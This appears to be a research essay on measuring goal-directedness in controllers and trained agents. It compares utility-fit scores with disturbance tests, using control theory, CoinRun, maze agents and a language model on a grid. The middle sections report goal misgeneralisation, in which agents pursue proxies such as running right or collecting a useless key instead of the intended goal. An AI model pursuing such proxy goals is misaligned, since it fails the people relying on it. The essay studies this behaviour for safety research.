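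The guarantee also depends on the class of utility functions allowed. MIT's lecture *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) requires positive weights and no cross terms, which are terms that multiply the state by the action. Cross terms allow a cost such as (u + kx)², where u is the action and x is the state, here the error. This cost penalises any departure from the rule u = −kx, so the rule is optimal however badly it controls the system. The utility function that rewarded the timer heater for following its own schedule worked in the same way. Mirkin's *Control Theory* teaches engineering students that every controller is optimal for some cost and that some optimal controllers don't make sense.

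### Equal resistance, unequal fit

Even a sensible cost can separate two rules that resist random disturbances equally well. Suppose a variable x should stay at 0. At each step the system adds an action u and the environment adds a random push d, which averages zero and has a variance of 1:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d(t), with u(t) = −k × x(t)

Each action multiplies the error by (1 − k), so the variance of x settles at 1 / [1 − (1 − k)²]. Gains of k = 0.5 and k = 1.5 both give 4/3. Without control, the variance would grow by 1 at every step and reach 100 after 100 steps, so both rules would then have a variance ratio of about 0.013.

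The two rules use very different amounts of effort. If the error is 10, the rule with a gain of 0.5 pushes by 5 and leaves an error of 5. The rule with a gain of 1.5 pushes by 15, overshoots, and leaves an error of −5. The average squared action is 1/3 with a gain of 0.5 and 3 with a gain of 1.5.

Now let the cost at each step be q × x² + r × u², with q and r positive. University of Washington's *Discrete-time Linear Quadratic Optimal Control* gives a general formula for the optimal gain, which here reduces to

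k = P / (r + P), where P = q + r × k² + (1 − k)² × P

The total future cost of an error x is P × x² if no further pushes arrive. Because r and P are positive, the optimal gain lies between 0 and 1. Eliminating P gives q/r = k² / (1 − k). A gain of 0.5 is optimal when q/r is 0.5. A gain of 1.5 would require q/r to be −4.5, which means rewarding either errors or effort. MIT's *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation* shows that adding noise with an average of zero, such as these random pushes, leaves the optimal rule unchanged.

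The rule with a gain of 1.5 is optimal for some quadratic cost if the cost can include cross terms between the error and the action. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves that in discrete time any stabilising linear rule is optimal for some quadratic cost that is positive whenever the error or the action isn't zero. A wide enough class of quadratic costs therefore fits both rules perfectly.

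### Scoring a continuous controller

MacDermott and colleagues assume that every variable has finitely many possible values, so an analyst has to limit the rules to a finite set of actions before comparing them on MEG. Suppose she allows 200 levels of action from −10 to 10.

With a cost of 0.5 × x² + u², the forecaster expects actions near −0.5 × x, scattered around it in a bell curve whose width she can choose. She predicts the rule with a gain of 0.5 almost perfectly, for a score of ln 200, or 5.3 per decision. The actions of the rule with a gain of 1.5 differ from −0.5 × x by the whole of x, which has a variance of 4/3. Her best bell curve has that variance too, and the score is

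ln 20 − ½ × ln(2πe × 4/3) = 1.43

The 20 is the width of the range of actions. The table also gives scores for a cost that ignores effort, and adds a rule with a gain of 1, which cancels the whole error at each step:

| Gain | Variance of x | Average squared action | MEG, error and effort | MEG, error only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 5.3 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.27 | 5.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 3 | 1.43 | 2.13 |

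If the utility function ignores effort, the scores rank the rules in the same order as the variances do. If it includes effort, the steadiest rule comes second, and two equally steady rules get very different scores. A system with this second utility function should accept some unsteadiness to reduce effort, so these results aren't errors in the score. But a disturbance test that measures only x can't detect that tradeoff.

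The score of 5.3 reflects the analyst's list of actions more than the controller. With 2,000 levels it would be 7.6, and it would grow without limit as levels were added, while the scores of the imperfectly predicted rules would hardly change. Any real controller has some jitter, which stops the growth. If the rule with a gain of 0.5 had jitter with a standard deviation of 0.1, its score would level off at about 3.9. Even then, doubling the range of allowed actions would add 0.69, although the controller never uses the extra range. Sampling more often also raises the total.

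Too few action levels would change the controller itself. If the only actions were −10, 0 and 10, and each rule chose the one closest to its intended action, the rule with a gain of 0.5 would do nothing until the error reached 10.

### When an optimal rule resists badly

The optimal rule in this example doesn't resist constant pushes well. Under a constant push, the variable settles where the action cancels the push, at an error of d/k. A push of 1 leaves an error of 2 with the optimal gain of 0.5, compared with 0.67 with a gain of 1.5. An experimenter who didn't know about the push would conclude that the optimal rule had a reference value of 2. The rule is optimal for pushes that average zero. A rule designed for constant pushes would also respond to the accumulated error.

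If the push alternates between +1 and −1, the ranking of the two rules reverses. The variable swings by 0.67 either side of its mean with a gain of 0.5, and by 2 with a gain of 1.5. Without control it would swing by only 0.5, so both rules, including the optimal one, increase the disturbance's effect.

This can't happen under Kalman's continuous-time theorem, but in discrete time the frequency condition is weaker. For the alternating push, the return difference is 1 − k/2, which is 0.75 for a gain of 0.5. *Guaranteed stability margins and singular value properties* shows more generally that a discrete-time optimal regulator can respond more strongly to some inputs than the uncontrolled system would. Shaked (1986), in *Guaranteed stability margins for the discrete-time linear quadratic optimal regulator*, derives guarantees that depend on the particular system, whereas the continuous-time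 margins are the same for every system. Postlethwaite (2000), answering an engineer's question, explained that the discrete-time margins approach their continuous-time values as the sampling rate rises. With a gain of 0.05 per step, the worst amplification in the example is under 3%.

No choice of gain avoids amplification here. For any gain between 0 and 2, the logarithm of the return difference averages zero over all frequencies, so a controller that resists slow pushes must amplify fast ones. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) describes the same trade-off in continuous time, where the amplification can in principle be spread thinly over ever higher frequencies, though this is rarely practical. Real heaters and motors also have a maximum output, which breaks the assumption of linearity. Deley and Franklin (1965) found that under such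 a limit the optimal rule is piecewise linear, with different gains in different regions.

Agents in reinforcement learning commonly discount later costs, giving them less weight, and *Discounted LQR* (2025) notes that the optimal rule may then not even keep the system stable. Suppose an error grows by 20% per step if nobody acts, the cost is 0.1 × x² + u², and each step counts half as much as the one before. The optimal gain is then about 0.14, which lets the error keep growing by about 6% per step. Without discounting, the optimal gain would be 0.49 and the error would shrink by 29% per step. The discounted rule is the only optimal policy for its utility function, so it would get the maximum MEG score even though the error keeps growing.

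### When the system has to estimate the state

Kalman's theorem also assumes that the controller can measure everything it needs. If it can't, it may estimate the missing variables from noisy measurements and then act as if the estimates were correct. For linear systems with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, this method is optimal given the information available, and a controller that uses it is called a linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) regulator. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that these regulators have no guaranteed stability margins.

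Doyle proved this with an unstable system that has two state variables, only one of which the controller measures. The controller assumes that its actions have a certain strength, and Doyle worked out how far the true strength can differ before the loop becomes unstable. If the weight on errors is 60 times the weight on effort, and the disturbance is 60 times as intense as the measurement noise, then by his formulas the loop is unstable when the actions are more than 1% stronger or more than 8% weaker than assumed. Raising either ratio narrows this range, which has no minimum width. If the controller could measure both variables, the loop would stay stable even if its actions were half as strong as assumed or a thousand times stronger.

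The LQG regulator is the best policy for its utility function given its information, so a utility-fit score would be high even when the system is close to instability. Doyle's example shows that optimality doesn't guarantee robustness, though it doesn't show that most such controllers are fragile. He concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design.

A similar model describes people in tasks like Powers's cursor experiments. Flach reports that researchers modelled human operators as estimating the state from delayed, noisy observations and then minimising a weighted sum of squared error and squared control velocity. The model fitted human performance over a wider range of frequencies than a simpler feedback model, but needed more parameters. People do resist disturbances in these tasks, but given Doyle's result, this is an empirical finding about people that doesn't follow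 from the model's optimality.

### Policies that are random on purpose

A different guarantee applies to soft-optimal policies. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning produces these policies by adding a bonus for randomness to the agent's reward. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that the bonus protects the agent against certain changes in its rewards and its environment.

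Eysenbach and Levine's simplest example has two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. With the entropy bonus at its standard weight, the best policy takes the better action 73% of the time. Suppose an adversary who knows the policy can change both rewards, but the average of exp(reduction) over the two actions can't exceed 1. If the adversary lowers one reward by 0.5, it must raise the other by at least 1.05, and it can't lower either by more than 0.69. An agent that always takes the better action earns 2 normally and 1.31 in the worst case. The policy that takes it 73% of the time earns an average of 1.73 normally and 1.62 in the worst case. This follows from their theorem that the worst-case reward equals the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, apart from a constant set by the adversary's limit.

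MEG ranks these policies in the opposite order. The policy that always takes the better action scores 0.69, and the one with the better worst case scores 0.11.

Their main theorem covers changes in how the environment responds to actions. A change counts as larger the more improbable it makes transitions that were probable in training, and the theorem limits the total change an adversary can make. Within that limit, the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many. In a worked example with linear dynamics, shifting every next state by a distance b adds b²/2 to the total, on top of about 5.6 for extra noise and other fixed terms.

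The guarantee applies to a different reward from the one the agent trains on. To do well on a positive reward r in altered environments, the agent has to train on a more pessimistic one: the logarithm of r, divided by the number of steps, plus a term that favours actions with uncertain results. Calculating that term requires knowledge of the environment, unless the noise is the same everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine also acknowledge that their set of changes differs from those control engineers normally use, and that the policies may not be robust to the usual ones.

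For discrete actions, they prove that the adversary's budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy. A soft-optimal policy's MEG is the maximum possible MEG minus this entropy, so each one-unit increase in MEG lowers the guaranteed minimum budget by one unit. A policy that acts completely at random has the largest guaranteed minimum, but it may earn too little reward to be worth protecting.

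Eysenbach and Levine also disturbed trained policies in simulation. In one task, a robot pushed a puck to a goal, and the puck was moved after 20 steps. Every policy did well without the disturbance, but only the one trained with the largest randomness bonus coped with the larger shifts. In another task, the robot had to put a peg in a hole. When the hole was moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres in the worst direction, the maximum entropy policy still succeeded and the standard one failed. Both failed when the hole was moved further. The maximum entropy policies had learned many routes to the goal, some of which still worked after the change. A policy with several routes can therefore keep earning its reward without cancelling the disturbance the way a thermostat does.

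## What happens when trained agents are disturbed?

Trained agents that look equally goal-directed in ordinary conditions can behave very differently once someone changes what they seem to be pursuing. In the best-known case, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested an agent in CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random reachable places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

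A utility-fit score on the training data couldn't have predicted this. When the coin is always at the right-hand end, each policy has the same expected utility under "get the coin" as under "reach the end", so the two goals get the same MEG. A high score would have shown only that the agent was pursuing one of them, or another goal that coincided with both.

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident even after they have been moved, so its success rate means little without a comparison. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. The baseline serves as the point of comparison, as the expected variance does in the test for the controlled variable.

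A little variety in training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that goal generalisation improved greatly when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses α for the share of training situations that separate the true goal from its proxy, so here α rose from zero to about 0.02. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level. Mazes required more variety. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept using location as a proxy until the cheese was placed across quite a large region in training.

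### What was the agent pursuing instead?

Moving the coin rules out the coin as the agent's goal but leaves at least two other candidates: moving right and going to the end wall. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so it wasn't aiming for the wall.

The agent's estimates of future reward would have suggested the wrong goal. They came from the critic, a second network that helps train the policy. The critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

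The goal "further right is better" has no reference value, just as "hotter is better" has none for the stuck heater. Suppose someone pushes the agent ten squares to the left. It keeps running right at the same speed, so it stays ten squares behind where it would have been, and its position has a variance ratio of 1. The agent can get round obstacles, as Juliet gets round the wall, without a position to return to.

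In other tests the proxy was a colour or a means to an end. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

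### Scoring the disturbed runs

Langosco and colleagues also applied the agent-versus-device criterion to runs in which the start or the goal had moved. This seems to be the closest that published work has come to combining a utility-fit measure with a disturbance. Orseau, who helped to devise the criterion, did the calculations on a small grid. The candidate goals were all the squares the agent could reach. As before, lower scores are better:

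| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, policy gets stuck | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Start and goal vary, policy reaches the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The last three rows show three ways a policy that solves the training maze might respond to a change. All three are compatible with a probability of 0.9999 in training. On the disturbed runs, the criterion separates the policy that gets stuck from the other two, but it gives the same probability to the policy that finds the moved goal and the one that ignores it. To tell those two apart, an analyst has to look at the reward or at which square best explains the path.

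Langosco and colleagues include this comparison in their definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires a low reward in the new conditions and a path that the agent description predicts better than the device description. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose. They didn't measure a variance ratio or anything like it, so their experiment doesn't test for a controlled variable.

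### Pushing an agent off its path

In an earlier study that came closer to a proper disturbance test, *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) pushed an agent on its way to a reward. The agent started in a wide corridor whose floor, either grass or sand, showed whether the reward was at the left or right end of a passage further on. The agent could see only one square around itself, so the cue was out of sight by the time the agent had to turn.

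One agent had an internal memory. The other didn't, but it could walk along the left or right wall and use its position as a reminder. Both almost always reached the reward. When the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor, the agent with a memory came back and reached the reward 99.6% of the time, while the agent without one usually continued along the new wall to the wrong end.

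Their figures allow a rough comparison of the two methods. For MEG, each run in the table counts as a single choice between two ends, with the cue as the agent's information and one point for the reward. For the variance ratio, the correct end counts as +1 and the wrong end as −1, and the experimenter is assumed to push the agent in half the runs. An agent that never corrected for a push would then have a ratio of 1.

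| | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the reward if not pushed | 99.6% | 98% |
| Reaches the reward if pushed | 99.6% | 6% |
| MEG without pushes (maximum 0.69) | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Variance ratio | 0.02 | 1.0 |

The scores are close because both agents did well in ordinary runs, but one corrects for the push almost perfectly and the other hardly at all. This is only one pair of agents, which the researchers chose to show a difference, but it shows that a trained agent can score near the maximum and still barely resist a particular push.

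During one agent's training in another maze, the type of floor always indicated which side had the reward. When Déletang and colleagues chose the side at random, that agent reached the reward only about half the time, because it was following the floor. Recalculating its MEG in the same way gives practically zero, down from 0.64 in the original conditions. A second agent, trained on all four combinations of floor and side, scores 0.67 in both conditions. Here, recalculating MEG under an intervention works as MacDermott and colleagues hoped.

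The effect of a change can also be gradual. An agent trained with rewards only in the southern quarter of a room found 99% of the rewards there, 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. An experimenter who moved the reward only to the west might have concluded that the agent generalised fairly well.

A single push may give only weak evidence, even when it is the right one. In a further experiment, a red and a blue agent stepped left or right together, one copying the other with occasional mistakes. The experimenters couldn't tell which was the leader by watching. When they forced red to the left and blue went left too, the probability that red was the leader rose from 50% to only 64%, because a leading blue would also have gone left half the time. At that rate, if blue matched ten forced steps in a row, the odds that red was the leader would be about 300 to 1.

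Kenton and colleagues later turned this kind of intervention into a formal procedure for finding agents. The 2020 experiments used small networks in simple grids. Déletang and colleagues warned that coming up with the right hypotheses and experiments took a lot of work and might not scale.

### Poles and chemical reactors

Disturbances during a run are routine in continuous control. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained agents without disturbances to balance a pole on a moving cart. They then disturbed the agents' actions, their observations, or the pole. The disturbances included random noise, a lasting step, a brief impulse and two repeating waves. The reward depended on squared error and squared effort, much like the cost for a linear quadratic regulator.

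Two of the training methods were PPO, a widely used algorithm, and SAC, a maximum entropy method. When a steady extra force acted on the cart, PPO's reward stayed almost ideal up to 5 newtons. SAC did slightly better than PPO at low forces but failed quickly as the force increased. Known-utility MEG depends only on expected utility, so if SAC also had the higher reward with no disturbance, it would have had the higher MEG score, despite being the worse choice for a cart that had to withstand large forces.

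This result is consistent with the guarantees Eysenbach and Levine proved for maximum entropy methods, but it shows that those guarantees may ensure little robustness to an ordinary push. Two other methods, which train the agent against an adversary to make it more robust, did no better overall than PPO.

Adding noise to the training didn't help much either. Agents trained without noise usually did best, even in noisy tests. But in CoinRun, a small amount of variety in where the coin was placed made a large difference. One likely reason is that an agent can learn from a randomly placed coin which of two goals earns the reward, while random noise on a cart doesn't help it distinguish between goals.

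A brief false observation had little effect on any of the agents, while repeated ones soon made them all fail. But when observations are disturbed, an agent can lose reward without losing control. If a thermostat's sensor reads two degrees too high, a good thermostat will keep the room two degrees too cold, because it is still controlling the temperature it senses.

Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, compared a trained policy with one that had feedback built in. Both ran a simulated reactor that turns substance A into B and then, if the reaction goes too far, into C. The aim was to keep the concentration of B at a setpoint by changing the cooling temperature, and to keep the volume steady by changing the inflow. The reward was

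r = −(eᵀQe + uᵀRu)

where e is the vector of errors, u the vector of actions, and Q and R the weights on each.

The ordinary policy was a neural network that chose the actions directly. In the other policy, a smaller network set the gains of a PID controller, a standard feedback device that responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The researchers then raised the concentration of A in the feed from its usual 1 mole per cubic metre to 1.75, a change neither policy could observe. The PID policy scored −1.38 and the ordinary one −1.76, a penalty about 28% larger.

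Bloor and colleagues explain that the PID layer responds to the error whatever caused it, while the ordinary policy had learned a compromise that tracked the setpoint poorly both before and after the change. A policy trained on a setpoint reward may therefore resist disturbances to that setpoint less well than a simple feedback loop would. The comparison is limited, though. Both policies had trained on feed concentrations of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.9, so 1.75 was within their training range. The reward also combines error with effort and covers the whole run, so it can't be converted into a variance ratio.

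Built-in feedback does not always help either. At cooling temperatures above about 390 kelvin, extra heat destroys B faster than the reactor makes it, so the effect of the controller's actions can reverse. In a test at this limit, a PID controller with fixed gains became unstable and scored −6.81. The combined policy also became unstable and scored −4.04. After further training that included these conditions, the combined policy learned to lower its gain and scored −2.07. This resembles the thermostat whose heater someone has altered to cool the room, except that here more training produced a policy that could handle the change.

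Rankings can also change with the size of a disturbance. In another simulated reactor, Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, changed the temperature of the incoming liquid for the middle third of each run. They measured each agent's shortfall from a controller that knew the process perfectly and could foresee the disturbance. Within the training range of 330 to 370 kelvin, the average shortfall was 76.58 for SAC and 138.97 for DDPG, another standard method. At 375 kelvin, just outside the range, it was 525.08 for SAC and 408.3 for DDPG. SAC's forceful corrections worked within the training range but overshot at 375 kelvin.

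These studies date from 2022 and 2024. *The Informational Cost of Agency* reports more recent experiments of the same kind.

### A language model and a useless key

Experimenters have also started to change the surroundings of language model agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square on a grid one step at a time. They gave it a text map of the whole grid because even leading models did badly when shown only part of a grid, which would have made it hard to tell a lack of skill from a lack of purpose.

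They first changed the tasks in ways that kept them equally difficult, by reflecting, rotating or transposing the grid, or by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures. This counts against the idea that the model simply preferred a direction or a corner, as the CoinRun agent did.

Next they blocked the way to the goal with a door and added a key that opened it. The model reached the goal in all 100 runs, collecting the key each time because it had to. "Reach the goal" and "collect the key, then reach the goal" fit these runs equally well. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

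The 75% is a share of a small number of mistakes, since about 97% of the model's moves were optimal. Some wrong moves would also go towards the key by chance. A stricter test gave the model two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and compared the results with those from an identical grid without a key. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it, but with about 100 runs of each, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

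Because the two routes are equally short, the model's preference for the one with the key doesn't affect its MEG for the goal, just as the greenhouse controller's tendency to open a particular vent didn't affect its score. An analyst would find the preference only by adding the key to the target variables.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may associate keys with progress in games. Déletang and colleagues' agents acquired such a habit directly from their training. When the door was open, an agent trained only with closed doors still took the key more than 99% of the time, compared with 51% for an agent trained with both open and closed doors. A language model's habits are harder to trace because they may come from text unrelated to the task.

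A bad move may also reflect a false belief about the grid. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This evidence is only suggestive, because the reconstruction got roughly 70% of squares right and, in most conditions, the real grid still predicted the model's moves better overall.

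They also tried to disturb these internal pictures directly, by replacing some of the model's internal activity with activity from a version of the grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The network could therefore read information about the goal from places where changing that information had no effect on behaviour.

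Low ability causes a similar problem for disturbance tests. An agent that doesn't recover from a push may not care about the outcome, or may not be able to restore it. The measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* accounts for ability, so a model doesn't lose points for building a low tower of blocks if it does so only because it measures the blocks badly.

The same idea works for recovery from a push. Suppose an agent gets back to its goal in 50% of runs, while random moves would get it back in 20%. If separate tests of its skills imply that it could manage 50%, it is doing as well as it can and scores 1. If they imply 80%, it has achieved half of its possible improvement over random moves and scores 0.5. The variance ratio would be the same in both cases.

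### Why these are only partial disturbance tests

Most of these experiments changed the layout before the run began. The coin was already in its new place when the CoinRun agent started, and GPT-OSS-20B saw each rotated grid from its first move. In a test for the controlled variable, the disturbance begins while the system is keeping the variable at its reference value, and it usually continues.

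How much this matters depends on the agent. If a policy depends only on the current state, pushing the agent to a square in the middle of a run is the same as starting it there. If the agent has a memory or a plan, the two can differ. An agent might plan a route at the start and follow it without looking again. It could handle every new layout perfectly yet never recover from a push. Even for an agent without a memory, a new layout can substitute for a push only if it leads to the same states. Déletang's agent without a memory did well from its usual starting point, and its weakness appeared only when the push put it beside the wrong wall.

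*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grid that separates several of these changes. One version moves the agent's starting position from the bottom to the right side. Another moves the obstacles by one square at every step, so the agent has to keep responding. A third shifts what the agent sees by one square in each direction, which disturbs the sensor. The last changes the rewards, which doesn't affect a policy that has finished learning. The moving obstacles are closest to what Powers did with his cursor, but the framework records success rates, not how well the agent holds a variable steady.

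The other main limitation is that success rates and rewards don't show why an agent reached its goal after a push. It may have corrected its course, or the push may not have mattered. To tell which, the experimenter needs to know what would have happened if the agent hadn't responded. This is especially clear with the balancing pole, which falls if nobody acts, whether or not anyone pushes it.

### A protocol for running both methods on one agent

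A good first experiment would use a small grid, because an analyst can compute MEG there for a known utility function. The agent could earn a point for every step it spends beside a beacon, which is usually in the north-east corner.

1. **Choose the candidate variables.** Before seeing any behaviour, the experimenter lists the agent's distance from the beacon, from the north-east corner and from the nearest wall. She takes the list of inputs from the agent's design, so that she doesn't credit it with information it can't sense.

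2. **Fix the utility classes.** For each variable, she allows minus the squared distance from any reference value that the agent can reach from every start, and only positive values of β. She also names a wider class that allows any function of the variable, and reports those results separately.

3. **Score ordinary runs.** She chooses the reference value and β using half of the runs and calculates the score on the other half. She divides it by the number of decisions and by the logarithm of the number of actions, which puts the maximum at 1.

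4. **Choose the disturbance sizes.** She tries out pushes on other agents, including a random one and a simple program that walks to the beacon. Glossop and colleagues chose a range from disturbances that all or most agents could handle to ones that none could. On this grid, pushes of one, three and six squares might cover it.

5. **Disturb the agent during pursuit.** At a random moment, she saves the state of the simulation and runs three copies with the same random numbers. She leaves the first alone. In the second, she pushes the agent or moves the beacon, with a coin toss to decide the direction. In the third, she makes the same change but replays the actions from the first copy, which shows where the variable would have gone if the agent hadn't responded. The variance ratio is the average squared difference between the second copy and the first, divided by the average squared difference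 between the third and the first. The simulator that Déletang and colleagues describe can already save, rewind and branch runs in this way.

6. **Check sensing and ability.** She hides the beacon and repeats the pushes. An agent that controls its distance from the beacon should now do worse. If an agent fails to return after a six-square push, she starts a new run from the same square. If it reaches the beacon from there, a lack of ability doesn't explain the failure.

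When the beacon is in the corner, a push changes the agent's distance from both by the same amount. A test has to separate the two distances, as moving the beacon does, to show which one the agent is controlling.

To compare the methods across agents, she could train 20 of them. Five would always find the beacon in the corner during training. The other 15 would find it elsewhere in 2%, 10% or 50% of training runs, with five agents at each level. For the first five, the beacon and the corner must have equal scores, so the scores can't be used to predict which variable the agent will defend. She should report those five agents separately and check whether the methods agree on the other 15.

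If the two measures agree, the variable with the highest score in ordinary runs should also have the lowest variance ratio for at least 12 of the 15 agents. Guessing among three variables would get about five right. Agents with higher scores for the beacon should also have lower variance ratios for it. With 15 agents, chance alone would produce a rank correlation stronger than about 0.52 in either direction only 5% of the time, but −0.8 or stronger would be a better threshold because two measures of the same property should be strongly correlated. Both results should also hold for the wider utility class, since otherwise the agreement would depend on which functions she had allowed.
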